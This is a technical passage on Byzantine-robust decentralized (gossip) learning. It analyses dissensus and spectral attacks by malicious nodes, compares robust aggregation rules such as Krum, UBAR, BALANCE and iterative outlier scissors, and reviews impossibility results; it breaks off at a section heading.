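In the fully connected example, one Byzantine node sends −9, 3 and 15 to three neighbours in the same round. Each message depends on its recipient's model and pull, so an attacker with several victims generally has to equivocate. Gaucher and colleagues therefore had to change the experimental code they built on, in which Byzantine nodes sent every honest node the same vector, calculated from the average of all honest models. In their version, Byzantine nodes send each victim a separate vector, calculated from that victim's model.

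An attacker with only one honest neighbour sends only one message, so it can carry out the attack without equivocating at all. Several such attackers can divide the victims among themselves. On the line of four, the difference between one shared attacker and two separate ones is stark:

| Byzantine neighbours of nodes 2 and 3, weight 1/4 at each | Messages | Gap between nodes 2 and 3 after one round |
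|---|---|---|
| One node linked to both, must send both the same value v | v to both | 50, whatever v is |
| One node linked to both, may equivocate | −200 and 400 | 200 |
| Two nodes with one link each, no equivocation | −200 and 400 | 200 |

The gap is 200 at the start, and without any attacker it would fall to 100. A shared attacker that can't equivocate actually brings the two nodes together faster, because it works like an additional link between them. (It can still drag both of them anywhere it likes by choosing an extreme v.)

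A channel that forces every node to send the same message to all its neighbours would therefore stop the attack in the second row of the table but not the one in the third. Preventing equivocation stops the dissensus attack only if it also keeps the attacker from targeting victims individually, for instance because all honest nodes receive every model and combine the same ones.

An attacker can also equivocate without trying to cancel the pull towards agreement. For example, it can send a backdoored model to only one neighbour, and the honest models may continue to converge while the backdoor spreads.

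### How much the attacker has to know

To attack node i using the formula from He and colleagues, the attacker needs to know only the current model of node i, the models of its honest neighbours, and the weights on the links to those neighbours. This is less than the omniscience that He and colleagues say the attack requires because it uses information about models from across the network.

The attacker receives some of the models it needs during normal training. Node i sends its model to all its neighbours, including the Byzantine ones, and on a fully connected network every other node does the same. The attacker also needs the honest messages of the current round before it sends its own, which is possible if it can wait until the others have sent theirs. On a sparse network, the models of node i's honest neighbours are harder to get, since the attacker may have no link to those nodes.

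Even then, the attacker could probably estimate the pull if it has both the model that the victim, node i, sent last round and the one node i sends now. The difference between the two models is the sum of the honest pull, the effect of the Byzantine messages, and one gradient step. The attacker knows its own messages and those of its accomplices, so with the mixing weights it can subtract their effect. This leaves last round's pull plus a gradient step that is often small.

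In the first example, with the honest neighbours fixed at 3 and 6 and negligible gradient steps, the attacker starts by returning node i's own model. The node moves from 0 to 2.25, which reveals the pull. In each later round, the attacker cancels the pull from the previous round. Node i oscillates and settles at 1.5, whereas it would reach 4.5 if the attacker kept returning the node's own model. The delayed attack is weaker than the original but still prevents two thirds of that movement. The attacker's estimate of the pull would be less reliable if the neighbours' models were also moving or the links changed every round.

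Researchers have mostly assumed that the attacker knows everything, as Gaucher and colleagues and He and colleagues do. The guarantees in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) likewise cover any omniscient attacker that can send different updates to different honest nodes within one round. However, experiments with an attacker that sees only its own links would be more useful for judging how likely a dissensus attack is in practice.

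### From zero to three attackers

He and colleagues measured the damage on a variant of the dumbbell network with 11 honest nodes and 0, 1, 2 or 3 Byzantine nodes that all used ε = 1.5. The honest nodes trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits for 1,500 iterations. The Byzantine nodes had matching positions in the two groups.

Adding attackers to a network would normally change the mixing weights among the honest nodes too. He et al. chose the weights on the Byzantine links to prevent this, so the spectral gap of the honest network was the same in every run. They also held the heterogeneity of the data constant, so only the Byzantine weight varied. At an honest node, this weight could be as high as b/(b + 3) for b attackers, which is 1/4 for one attacker, 2/5 for two and 1/2 for three.

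The honest nodes in these runs used ClippedGossip, He and colleagues' proposed defense, which limits how far a neighbour's model can pull a node. The runs therefore measure the attack's effect despite a defense, and nodes using plain gossip would presumably have done worse. Clipping is also a reason to expect more attackers to do more harm, even though ε stays the same. At the upper limits above, a single attacker would have to send a model whose distance from the victim's own is six times the length of the honest pull, while three attackers would each need only three times that length. Clipping is more likely to shorten the longer distance, and whatever it removes no longer cancels the honest pull.

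Accuracy dropped considerably as the Byzantine weight increased. At the end, He and colleagues evaluated the average of all honest models and the average within each group. At high Byzantine weights, the overall average did worse than the group averages. If the attackers had only made every model a little worse, one would expect the overall average to be at least as good as the group averages. He and colleagues conclude that the groups had in effect lost contact and were settling on different solutions. Two networks can each classify digits well with quite different parameters, while a model halfway between them may classify them poorly.

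Averaging the nodes' models once at the end of training can't be relied on to repair this damage, even if all the attackers have left by then. It helped Zhu and colleagues after very sparse gossip but failed when nodes had exchanged nothing during training, and a successful dissensus attack moves a network towards that situation.

The default settings that He and colleagues list for the digit experiments specify a single repetition, so the spread between runs is unknown. They also used no other attack at the same Byzantine weights in this experiment, so it can't distinguish the harm caused by cancelling the pull from the harm that three badly behaved neighbours would do anyway. Still, the gap between the two kinds of average is hard to explain without some loss of contact between the groups.

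## Splitting the network along its weakest links (the spectral attack)

Gaucher and colleagues introduced the *spectral heterogeneity attack* in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*. Dissensus creates mostly local differences, but this attack is designed to create disagreement between two halves of a network that are poorly connected to each other, which is the kind gossip removes most slowly.

### A round as gossip plus a disturbance

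Whatever defense the honest nodes use, one round can take the form of ordinary gossip plus a disturbance:

x ← (I − ηL)x + ηE

Here x lists the honest models, L is the Laplacian of the honest network and η is the step size. The product ηE_i is the difference between the step node i took and the step it would have taken with only its honest neighbours. Some of that difference comes from the defense, which may discard or shorten honest models. To design the attack, Gaucher and colleagues treat the whole difference as the attacker's choice and write E_i = ζ_i a_i, where a_i is the direction of the push on node i and ζ_i is its strength.

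Suppose the attacker disturbs one round and the nodes then gossip undisturbed for s more. As in the derivation of dissensus, disagreement is the sum of w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the honest links. For a small disturbance, its effect on the final disagreement is about

2η ⟨L(I − ηL)^(2s+1) x, E⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the best push on node i points along the i-th entry of L(I − ηL)^(2s+1) x. If s is 0 and η is small, this is nearly Lx, the dissensus direction.

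For larger s, it helps to split x into the eigenvectors of L. One honest round multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue µ by 1 − ηµ, so that pattern enters the formula with the factor µ(1 − ηµ)^(2s+1). All these factors shrink as s grows (for η up to 1/µmax), but the one for µ2 shrinks most slowly. On the line of four nodes with link weights of 1/4 and η = 1, the factor for µ2 is already about 100 times the next largest at s = 5. In the limit only one pattern matters, the eigenvector that belongs to µ2. This is the *Fiedler vector*, e, and the spectral attack pushes node i in the direction

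a_i = e_i · Σ_k e_k x_k

where e has length 1. For whole models, the sum on the right is itself a list of millions of numbers, roughly the difference between the models in one half of the network and those in the other. The attacker pushes every victim along this same line, forwards if e_i is positive and backwards if it is negative.

### Why the signs mark a weak cut

The Fiedler vector is, by the formula for µ2 given earlier, the mean-zero pattern with the smallest total weighted difference across links for its overall size. Nodes with strong links between them must have similar entries, because a large difference there would add a lot to the total. But the entries can't all be similar, since they have to add up to zero. A change from negative to positive adds least to the total where links are few or carry little weight, so the signs tend to divide the network at a bottleneck.

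On the line of four, e is (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65), and its sign changes across the middle link. If the weight of that link falls from 0.25 to 0.025, e becomes about (−0.52, −0.47, 0.47, 0.52). The two nodes in each half now have almost the same entry, and nearly all of the change in e along the line happens across the weak link.

A bottleneck also makes the attacker's pattern fade more slowly. Honest gossip halves the pattern in between four and five rounds with equal weights, but takes about 29 rounds with the weak middle link. To keep the pattern from shrinking, the attacker has to replace only a fraction µ2 of it per round, which is 14.6% with equal weights and 2.4% with the weak link.

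### Four nodes in a line

In this example, the four nodes hold the values 0, 0, 10 and 10. Every link has weight 1 in the table's dissensus column, and using another weight for all links would only rescale that column.

| Node | Holds | Dissensus direction | Fiedler entry | Spectral direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −0.27 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
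| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 | 6.0 |

The dissensus attack doesn't push the end nodes, because each already matches its only neighbour and there is no pull between them to cancel. The spectral attack pushes all four nodes, with the strongest push on the end nodes.

To compare the attacks fairly, we give both the same total push in one round, measured by the sum of the squared pushes, and then let the nodes gossip undisturbed for two rounds. Every link has weight 1/4. Dissensus moves nodes 2 and 3 apart by 2.5 each, which exactly cancels their pull on each other. The spectral attack moves nodes 1 to 4 by −2.31, −0.96, 0.96 and 2.31.

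| | Disagreement across links, attacked round | Consensus distance, attacked round | Disagreement across links, two rounds later | Consensus distance, two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.4 | 15.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Dissensus | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| Spectral | 19.4 | 32.7 | 10.1 | 17.3 |

Dissensus does more damage to agreement between neighbours in the attacked round, as expected from its derivation, but two rounds later the spectral attack does more damage on both measures. The attacker doesn't have to plan far ahead to get this benefit. If it allows for one honest round after the disturbed one, the best small pushes on the end and middle nodes are in the ratio 2.33 to 1, close to the Fiedler vector's 2.41 to 1.

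### Choosing the strength for each victim

The direction is of little use if the victim's defense discards the message. In the earlier example, node i holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold 3 and 6, and a third neighbour is Byzantine. All four models have weight 1/4. Suppose node i now discards the model farthest from its own.

| Attacker sends | Node i discards | Node i moves from 0 to |
|---|---|---|
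| −9 | −9 | 2.25 |
| −5.9 | 6 | −0.725 |
| −3 | 6 | 0 |

The value −9 would have kept node i from moving under plain gossip. Here, node i moves to 2.25, as it would without a Byzantine neighbour. If the attacker instead sends a value slightly closer to node i than the farthest honest model is, node i discards that honest model and moves the wrong way.

Gaucher and colleagues choose the attack strength ζ_i automatically. A Byzantine neighbour of node i sends x_i + ζ_i a_i. A line search against the node's actual aggregation rule picks the ζ_i that maximises the distance between the step node i takes and the step it would have taken with its honest neighbours alone. The search runs separately for every victim, since a strength that gets past one node's filter may fail at another. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a badly tuned attack can make a trimming defense look much better than it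 is, because the defense removes the malicious messages and training continues as if nobody had attacked.

This search covers only the next round, even though the direction comes from a long-term calculation. It can also move the honest average. The entries of e add up to zero, so equal strengths would leave the average unchanged, but different strengths generally shift it.

The spectral attack requires more knowledge than dissensus, because the Fiedler vector depends on the layout of the whole honest network and the sum Σ_k e_k x_k includes every honest model. In practice an attacker might manage with less. If the layout is fixed, it can compute e once, and if the nodes within each half mostly agree, a few models from each side should give a fair estimate of the sum.

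### Tests on handwritten digits

The main experiment used 26 honest nodes in two fully connected groups of 13, with each node also linked to eight nodes in the other group. All links had weight 1, so the Byzantine weight b was the number of Byzantine neighbours each honest node had. For this network µ2 is 16, and no method can offer a guarantee based on µ2 alone once b reaches 8, which is half of µ2.

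In an earlier version of their paper, Gaucher and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 300 steps with one gossip round per step. The digits were distributed only slightly unevenly across the nodes. Gaucher and colleagues varied b from 2 to 10, ran each setting with five random seeds, and tested three defenses: ClippedGossip with its practical threshold, a trimming rule that discards the most distant models, and CS+, their own clipping rule.

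Besides the spectral and dissensus attacks, they ran two attacks from server-based training. *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE) shifts each parameter in proportion to its spread among the honest models, so that the result doesn't stand out. *Fall of Empires* (FOE) is the inner product manipulation that He and colleagues started from. In this version, it pushes each victim along the negative of the average honest model. All four attacks used the line search.

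The spectral attack broke both ClippedGossip and the trimming rule at a lower Byzantine weight than dissensus or ALIE needed. ClippedGossip and CS+ performed about equally well at weights below 9. Gaucher and colleagues conclude from their experiments that trimming fails before the limit of 8. They don't claim that the spectral attack beat FOE.

The published version repeats the experiment with more uneven data, weights from 1 to 11, and a fourth defense, *iterative outlier scissors*, which removes outlying models one at a time. Gaucher and colleagues again found the spectral attack more damaging than dissensus and ALIE, this time against all the defenses except CS+, which held up well. But they ran each setting only once, so small differences between the curves mean little.

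Their explanation is that the network's connectivity was the main limit on robustness in such an easy learning task. But the network was not especially badly connected. The conference poster for *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) describes the two groups as weakly connected, yet 104 of the 260 honest links run between them. The network's eigenvalues imply that a round of honest gossip at the step size they used shrinks a split between the groups to about 36% of its size. The next most persistent pattern shrinks to 31%, so the spectral attack's damage lasts only slightly longer than damage in that pattern would. The attack may have gained as much from pushing all 13 nodes of a group in the same direction, which kept them from averaging out the error among themselves.

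A true bottleneck would suit the attack better but would be a poor test of defenses. With only one link between the groups, µ2 would be at most 0.15, and even one Byzantine neighbour per node would far exceed what any guarantee based on µ2 could cover.

### Colour photographs and plain averaging

The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are more mixed. In the earlier version, Gaucher and colleagues used the same network with b = 5, well below the limit of 8, and trained for 2,000 steps. The trimming rule failed under the spectral attack, while both clipping rules survived it but failed under FOE. An attack that ignores the shape of the network can therefore be more dangerous to some defenses than the spectral attack. Training was slow, so they ran each setting only once.

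For the published version, they trained for 5,000 steps on a smaller network of two groups of eight, with µ2 = 12. (The paper gives b as 1 in one place and 3 in another.) They note that changes in training loss did not always show up in test accuracy, particularly under the spectral and dissensus attacks. These attacks can evidently raise the loss without hurting classification much, so accuracy is the better guide to practical harm.

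They also ran a test without training, in which the nodes only averaged. On the network of 26, each node held five numbers. The first was near 5 in one group and near −5 in the other, and the rest were near 0. After 100 rounds they measured how far the nodes were from the original honest average. This is a clean test of the defenses, but it is poor at distinguishing the spectral attack from dissensus because the starting values are almost exactly a multiple of the Fiedler vector. For such a pattern Lx is 16 times x, so the two attacks begin by pushing in nearly the same direction.

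*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* reports averaging tests on two other networks. On one, a fully connected network of 20 nodes, the spectral attack did significantly more damage than dissensus, and so did a simple attack that pushed every victim in one fixed direction. With equal weights, all patterns of disagreement on such a network decay at the same rate, so a bottleneck can't explain this result. The measured error includes any shift in the honest average, which may explain why pushing many nodes the same way did so much damage.

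The second network was a torus, a grid whose edges wrap round, with one extra honest node linked to all the others. It had 16 honest nodes, each with two Byzantine neighbours. On this network, only the spectral attack disrupted He and colleagues' clipping rule.

### Where to put the attackers

Gaucher and colleagues leave open which nodes an attacker should take over in a given network. Their training experiments don't address this, because every honest node had the same Byzantine weight. They note that the same network can fall within or outside their guarantees, depending on whether the Byzantine nodes are well spread or deliberately placed.

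Taking over a node gives the attacker weight at the node's neighbours and removes the node from the honest network. The removal can matter more at a bottleneck. For example, suppose two fully connected groups of five nodes are joined by two links that share no nodes, and every link in the network has weight 1. If the attacker takes over a node without a link to the other group, µ2 for the remaining honest nodes is 0.70. If it takes over one of the four nodes with such a link, µ2 is 0.33. In both cases, no honest node has more than one Byzantine neighbour.

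This favours nodes at the bottleneck, but judging by the Fiedler vector, the best victims may be elsewhere. On the line of four, a push on an end node adds 2.4 times as much to the lasting split as the same push on a middle node. However, the defense may block the push on an end node. Suppose the nodes hold 0, 0, 10 and 10, and each discards the most distant model it receives. Node 1 holds the same value as its only honest neighbour, so it will reject anything the attacker sends except 0. Node 2 has an honest neighbour 10 away, so it will accept −9.9. An attacker facing such a filter may therefore have to start in the middle and move outwards as disagreement spreads. The best places for a fixed number of Byzantine nodes depend on the defense as well as the network.

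## Why filtering each neighbourhood misses these attacks

The simplest way to defend gossip is to have each node act as its own server, combining its neighbours' models with a robust aggregation rule instead of a plain average. Some of these rules come from server-based training, and others were designed for neighbourhoods. They stop many crude attacks, but an attacker can often get round them by equivocating or by trying to keep the nodes from agreeing.

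### Six rules

A node combining S models, including its own, has S values for each parameter. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of those values. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Because both rules treat each parameter separately, they can produce a model that no weighted average of the S models could give. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

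The *geometric median* treats each model as a whole. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the models:

v = argmin Σ_j ‖v − x_j‖

With *Krum*, the node adopts one of the S models unchanged. It estimates the number q of Byzantine senders and gives each model x_j the score

Σ_k ‖x_j − x_k‖², summed over the S − q − 2 other models nearest to x_j

The lowest score wins, so Krum favours a model in the middle of a dense cluster.

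*UBAR*, which Guo and colleagues first called Mozi, uses the node's own model as the reference, since no attacker can replace it. The node needs an estimate ρ_i of the share of its neighbours that are honest. It keeps that share of the neighbours' models, choosing the ones nearest to its own. It then tests these on its current batch of training examples and keeps those with an error no higher than its own model's. (If none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest error.) With R_i for the average of the models it keeps and a for the weight of its own model, the update is

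x_i ← a x_i + (1 − a) R_i − α g_i

*BALANCE*, the method of Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, has a single test. In round t of T, node i accepts the model of neighbour j if

‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ c · e^(−κt/T) · ‖x_i‖

The node averages the models it accepts and mixes the result with its own model. In the experiments, c was 0.3 and κ was 1, so an accepted model could differ from the node's own by up to 30% of the size of the node's model at the start and 11% at the end.

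For example, suppose a node holds 10, its honest neighbours hold 11, 12 and 14, and a Byzantine neighbour sends 100. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, Krum uses q = 1, and UBAR keeps three of the four neighbours' models. For UBAR's error test, assume 13 fits the node's batch best. UBAR and BALANCE give the node's own model a weight of one half.

| Rule | New value, before the gradient step |
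|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 |
| Geometric median | 12 |
| Krum | 11 |
| UBAR | 11.2 |
| BALANCE, first round | 10.75 |

Every rule except the plain average handles the value of 100. BALANCE also rejects the honest value of 14, because it is 4 away and the limit is 3.

### Each node filters alone

When a server applies a good aggregation rule, every machine receives the same result, which is near the honest average. If each node applies the rule separately, two nodes can get results that are both reasonably near the honest average but on opposite sides of it.

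Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, 0, 10 and 10, and a fifth, Byzantine node is linked to all of them, as they are to one another. The Byzantine node sends 0 to the nodes at 0 and 10 to the nodes at 10. If it had to send every node the same value, the honest nodes would all combine the same five numbers, so any of the four server rules would bring them to agreement in one round.

| Rule | Nodes at 0 move to | Nodes at 10 move to |
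|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 10 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 10 |
| Krum (q = 1) | 0 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Five nodes are enough to tolerate one Byzantine node, so the first three rows reflect weaknesses in the rules themselves, not the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues. The trimmed mean cuts the gap to a third or less each round, whatever the Byzantine node sends. But under all four rules, a node can't tell from its own five numbers that the others received something different.

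### A majority around one node

If at most q of a node's inputs are Byzantine and the node drops the q largest and q smallest values, the remaining values all lie within the range of the honest ones. The median also lies within this range if most inputs are honest. But if three of five inputs are Byzantine and all equal 1,000, the median is 1,000.

A server faces this problem only when most of the machines are dishonest, but a node can face it when very few are, if those few are concentrated among its neighbours, whether deliberately or by chance. In a network of 1,000 nodes where each node has four neighbours and 200 randomly placed nodes are Byzantine, about 22 of the 800 honest nodes would have three or more Byzantine neighbours.

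Guarantees for these rules therefore often assume what He and colleagues call an honest majority everywhere. They tested this assumption on a ring of five honest nodes that all had the same kind of data. They first attached two Byzantine nodes to each honest one, so every honest node combined three honest models, including its own, with two Byzantine ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median could sometimes withstand this attack. Attaching an eleventh Byzantine node to one of the five gave that honest node three models of each kind, and this always ruined training across the whole network under both rules. ClippedGossip still worked.

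The damage probably spread because the captured node sent its bad model to both honest neighbours. Each neighbour then had three bad models out of five and lost its honest majority too. But Byzantine nodes already made up two thirds of this network before the eleventh was added, so the ring shows what happens when nodes lose their local majority, but not how few attackers that takes.

Earlier guarantees for the trimmed mean hold only under even stricter conditions. According to He and colleagues' summary, each honest node needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours, where b is the maximum number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network, and the honest nodes must stay connected after any b links are removed. If up to ten nodes can be Byzantine, each honest node needs at least 21 neighbours. The dumbbell network fails the connectivity condition even for b = 1, because removing its single bridge splits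 it in two.

### Messages close to the victim's own model

UBAR and BALANCE are more likely to accept a model the closer it is to the node's own. A Byzantine neighbour can exploit this by sending the node a copy of its own model. The copy is at zero distance from the node's model and has the same error, so it passes both of UBAR's tests.

Guo and colleagues set ρ_i to 0.4 for all honest nodes in their experiments, so a node with five neighbours keeps only the two nearest models. If two of its neighbours are Byzantine and return its own model, the node keeps only those copies and trains alone, even though 60% of its neighbours are honest and UBAR requires only 40%. For a node that can't estimate ρ_i, Guo and colleagues suggest assuming just one honest neighbour. The node would then keep only the nearest model, so a single attacker could isolate it by returning its own model.

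Under BALANCE, returned copies dilute the honest models but don't displace them, because a node doesn't accept a fixed number of models. An attacker can do more by sending values just inside the limit. This example uses the five nodes from the table above with 100 added to every value, because the limit depends on the size of the node's own model and a node at exactly 0 would accept only copies of itself. In the first round, a node at 100 accepts anything from 70 to 130, and a node at 110 anything from 77 to 143. The Byzantine node sends 70 to the low pair and 143 to the high pair. They move to about 98.8 and 111.6, so the gap grows from 10 to 12.9. Without the attacker, it would have fallen to 3.3.

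The shrinking limit does help. With the limit for the last round, the same strategy would leave a gap of 7.9, so the attacker could slow agreement in that round but not reverse it. However, a limit that shrinks too fast shuts out honest neighbours. Fang and colleagues found that errors rose when c was too large, because nodes accepted malicious models, and when κ was too large, because nodes rejected honest ones.

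### Honest models that look like outliers

The dumbbell experiment described earlier had no attackers, but each group of ten nodes had only half of the digits. Each bridge node has nine neighbours in its own group and one in the other. Suppose the ten models in its group, including its own, equal 0 and the one from across the bridge equals 100. Plain gossip with equal weights moves the node to 9.1. The median, the geometric median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end all leave it at 0.

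UBAR's error test creates a further problem. In their experiment, He and colleagues set UBAR to keep 99% of the neighbours, so its distance test can have removed at most one of the ten. But a model that has learned only the digits 5 to 9 does badly on a batch of 0 to 4, so it would fail the error test even if it passed the distance test. Over 900 iterations, none of the three filters tested (UBAR, the trimmed mean and the geometric median) got the first group past 50% accuracy, while ClippedGossip performed about as well as plain gossip.

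It took two remedies together to get all three filters (the trimmed mean, the geometric median and UBAR) past 50%. One was *bucketing*, in which a node puts the received models into random pairs, averages each pair and applies the rule to the averages. Bucketing alone took the trimmed mean above 50%, but the geometric median gained only one percentage point and UBAR almost nothing. The other remedy was a second link between the groups. It nearly doubled the spectral gap, from 0.0154 to 0.0286, and sped up plain gossip and ClippedGossip. With the second link alone, the three filters remained at 50%, because a node that discards everything from the other group gains little from another link to it.

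This can happen even when the data are identically distributed. On the same kind of network, He and colleagues trained larger models on the CIFAR-10 photographs with such data and again no attackers. Under the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each group's averaged model passed 80% accuracy, but the average over all 20 nodes stayed below 30%. Each group had found a good solution, but averaging the two solutions gave a poor model. The digit runs with identically distributed data showed no such problem, but those runs measured only the first group's average, which can't reveal a split.

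A likely explanation is that small random differences between the groups made the model at the bridge an outlier, and once the nodes there began to discard it, nothing held the groups together. An attacker could exploit this by pushing two groups far enough apart that the filters then keep them separated.

The test with four nodes in a line, holding 0, 0, 200 and 200, shows the same effect under a dissensus attack. He and colleagues attached Byzantine nodes to the two middle nodes and used a weak attack (ε = 0.05). If node 2 has one Byzantine neighbour and every link has weight 1/4, the attacker sends −10, so node 2 combines −10, 0, 0 and 200. The median and the trimmed mean, after dropping one value at each end, are both 0, so node 2 doesn't move. By symmetry, neither does node 3.

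The attacker hardly matters in this example, because the median of 0, 0 and 200 is also 0. The median and the ordinary trimmed mean failed to bring the nodes together, which He et al. also blame on the starting values. A median that accounted for the mixing weights also failed. A weighted trimmed mean did better than the other filters, but worse than ClippedGossip when the spectral gap was small and the Byzantine weight large. Its advantage presumably comes from trimming weight instead of whole messages. If node 3 has weight 0.25 and the attacker 0.05, a node that trims 0.05 from each end still gives node 3 a weight of 0.20.

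Fang and colleagues measured the effect of uneven data in a denser network. They trained 20 nodes with ten neighbours each on handwritten digits and reported the highest error at any honest node. In the milder setting, about 80% of a node's examples came from a single digit. In the harsher one, each node had examples of only three digits. The table gives the errors when no node was attacking.

| Rule | Mostly one digit, some of the others | Only three digits |
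|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 17% |
| Krum | 10% | 46% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 56% |
| UBAR | 14% | 42% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 10% |

A node that trained alone on three digits would get about 70% of the test wrong, so the worst-off node gained fairly little from its ten honest neighbours when using the median. BALANCE did as well as plain averaging, apparently because its limit was loose enough to let honest models through. It did less well in Li and colleagues' runs on clothing images, where accuracy differed greatly between nodes.

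### Losing the honest average

Even when filtering nodes agree, they may agree on a value other than the honest average. Ordinary gossip preserves this average because its weights are symmetric. A filter breaks the symmetry whenever node i discards node j's model but node j keeps node i's.

Suppose four honest nodes, all linked to one another, hold models with values 0, 1, 2 and 9. Each discards the model farthest from its own and averages the remaining three. The nodes at 0, 1 and 2 all discard 9 and move to 1. The node at 9 discards 0 and moves to 4. The honest average falls from 3 to 1.75 in one round, with no attacker present. If the nodes keep repeating this step, all four approach 1. If only the node at 9 had a certain kind of data, the others would learn nothing from that data.

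Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, analyse this with a *virtual mixing matrix*. They compare a rule's output at each honest node with a weighted average of the models of that node and its honest neighbours. Each row of the matrix holds one node's weights, which sum to 1. If every column also sums to 1, the matrix is *doubly stochastic*, and averaging with these weights preserves the honest mean. A column sum is the total influence of one node's model on the next round. In the example, the columns for the nodes at 0, 1, 2 and 9 sum to 1, 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3.

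A related paper, *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023), measures the imbalance as the average squared difference between the column sums and 1:

χ² = (1/n) ‖Wᵀ1 − 1‖²

Here W is the virtual mixing matrix, n is the number of honest nodes, and the bold 1 is a list of n ones. The example gives χ² = 1/6, while symmetric gossip always gives 0.

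Wu and colleagues prove that an unbalanced matrix increases the error left at the end of training, as does a rule whose result is far from the weighted average. They argue that many rules designed for use with a server have both faults and fail to bring nodes to agreement even when every node is honest. In one of their experiments, ten honest and two Byzantine nodes had heterogeneous data, each pair was linked with probability 0.7, and the Byzantine nodes reversed the signs of their messages. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all did poorly, even though each has worked well with a server.

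Their own rule, iterative outlier scissors (IOS), starts from symmetric mixing weights that sum to 1 in every row and column. The node computes the weighted average of all its models, discards the model farthest from that average (never its own) and repeats this with the remaining models until it has discarded as many as it estimates to be Byzantine. Their analysis favours IOS, which also had the highest accuracy in the experiment, but it can still move the honest average when it discards honest models. With the values 0, 1, 2 and 9, equal weights and one model to discard, IOS removes the same models as before, and the average again drops to 1.75. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) states more generally that the matrices for popular rules, including the trimmed mean and IOS, need not be doubly stochastic.

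An equivocating attacker can choose its messages so that some nodes discard a particular honest neighbour. This reduces the influence of that neighbour's data without the attacker sending anything extreme.

### Where the filters work

Filters do better on networks without a severe bottleneck. He and colleagues tested a random network of ten honest nodes (spectral gap 0.084) and a torus of nine (0.131), each with two Byzantine nodes and heterogeneous data. Under several attacks taken from server-based training, the geometric median did very well, second only to ClippedGossip. The filters generally did better on the torus, which had the larger gap.

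Fang and colleagues also ran the dissensus attack on their 20 nodes, four of which were Byzantine, with the milder of the two data splits. The highest error at an honest node was 91% for plain averaging, 87% for the median and 86% for the trimmed mean, compared with 23% for UBAR, 15% for Krum and 10% for BALANCE. A node that trained alone had an error of 29%. So on a dense network, some filters keep most of the benefit of training together despite this attack, while others leave a node far worse off than if it had trained alone.

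UBAR has the strongest claimed guarantee, a correct model at every honest node against any number of Byzantine nodes, but Guo and colleagues prove only how much computation it needs. They assume that all nodes have the same kind of data and that each node knows its share of honest neighbours. In tests with 30 honest nodes, UBAR was the only method to withstand all three attacks when half of the network was Byzantine, and it combined the models in about an eighth of the time Krum took. However, Guo and colleagues describe the Byzantine nodes as broadcasting their models and don't consider equivocation.

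BALANCE's threat model allows for equivocation, and its nodes don't need to know how many neighbours are Byzantine. Fang and colleagues tested equivocation at least indirectly when they ran the dissensus attack, because an attacker with several victims generally has to equivocate to carry it out. They also designed an attack in which the attacker knows the rule and every honest model. It raised BALANCE's highest error on the handwritten digits only from 10% to 11%.

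The theory behind BALANCE is weaker than these results. Fang and colleagues prove that each honest model comes close to a point where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as in training without attackers. Unlike their experiments, the proof assumes identically distributed data. It also assumes that no honest model's gradient is longer than some limit G, so the squared gradient already can't exceed G². At the largest c the theorem allows, the part of its bound that covers accepted malicious models is at least 16G². The bound therefore improves on G² only if c is less than a sixteenth of that maximum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that honest models agree, because it bounds each model's error separately.

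## How many dishonest links any method can survive

A better rule could avoid some of the failures described so far, but two proofs show limits that apply to every rule. Like the argument of Fischer and colleagues, both describe two different situations in which honest nodes receive exactly the same messages. However, they measure the attacker by its links instead of its share of the nodes.

### One node that pretends to be a whole group

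He et al. prove their result (Theorem II) on a dumbbell network with two groups, A and B, of m honest nodes each. One Byzantine node has one link into each group. Every honest node holds 0 or 1 and should finish near the average of the honest nodes' values. The nodes in A all hold 0.

Two links lead out of A. One seems to lead to a group of m nodes holding 0, and the other to a group of m nodes holding 1. Only one of these groups exists. The Byzantine node simulates the other by running the agreed program for m imaginary nodes and sending the messages they would send.

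| | B holds | The Byzantine node simulates a group holding | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A can't tell which of its two links leads to honest nodes, so it must finish with the same number in both worlds. The correct number is 0 in world 1 and 0.5 in world 2, so the best compromise is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in both.

Larger groups don't reduce this error. Increasing the group size from ten nodes to 1,000 reduces the Byzantine node's share of the network's links from 2 of 93 to 2 of 999,003, but A is still off by at least 0.25 in one of the worlds.

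The attack works without equivocation, because the imaginary group can behave consistently towards A and B. A channel that forces the Byzantine node to send both groups the same message therefore wouldn't stop it. The attack does require that A not know how many nodes exist or who they are.

### What a membership list and signatures would change

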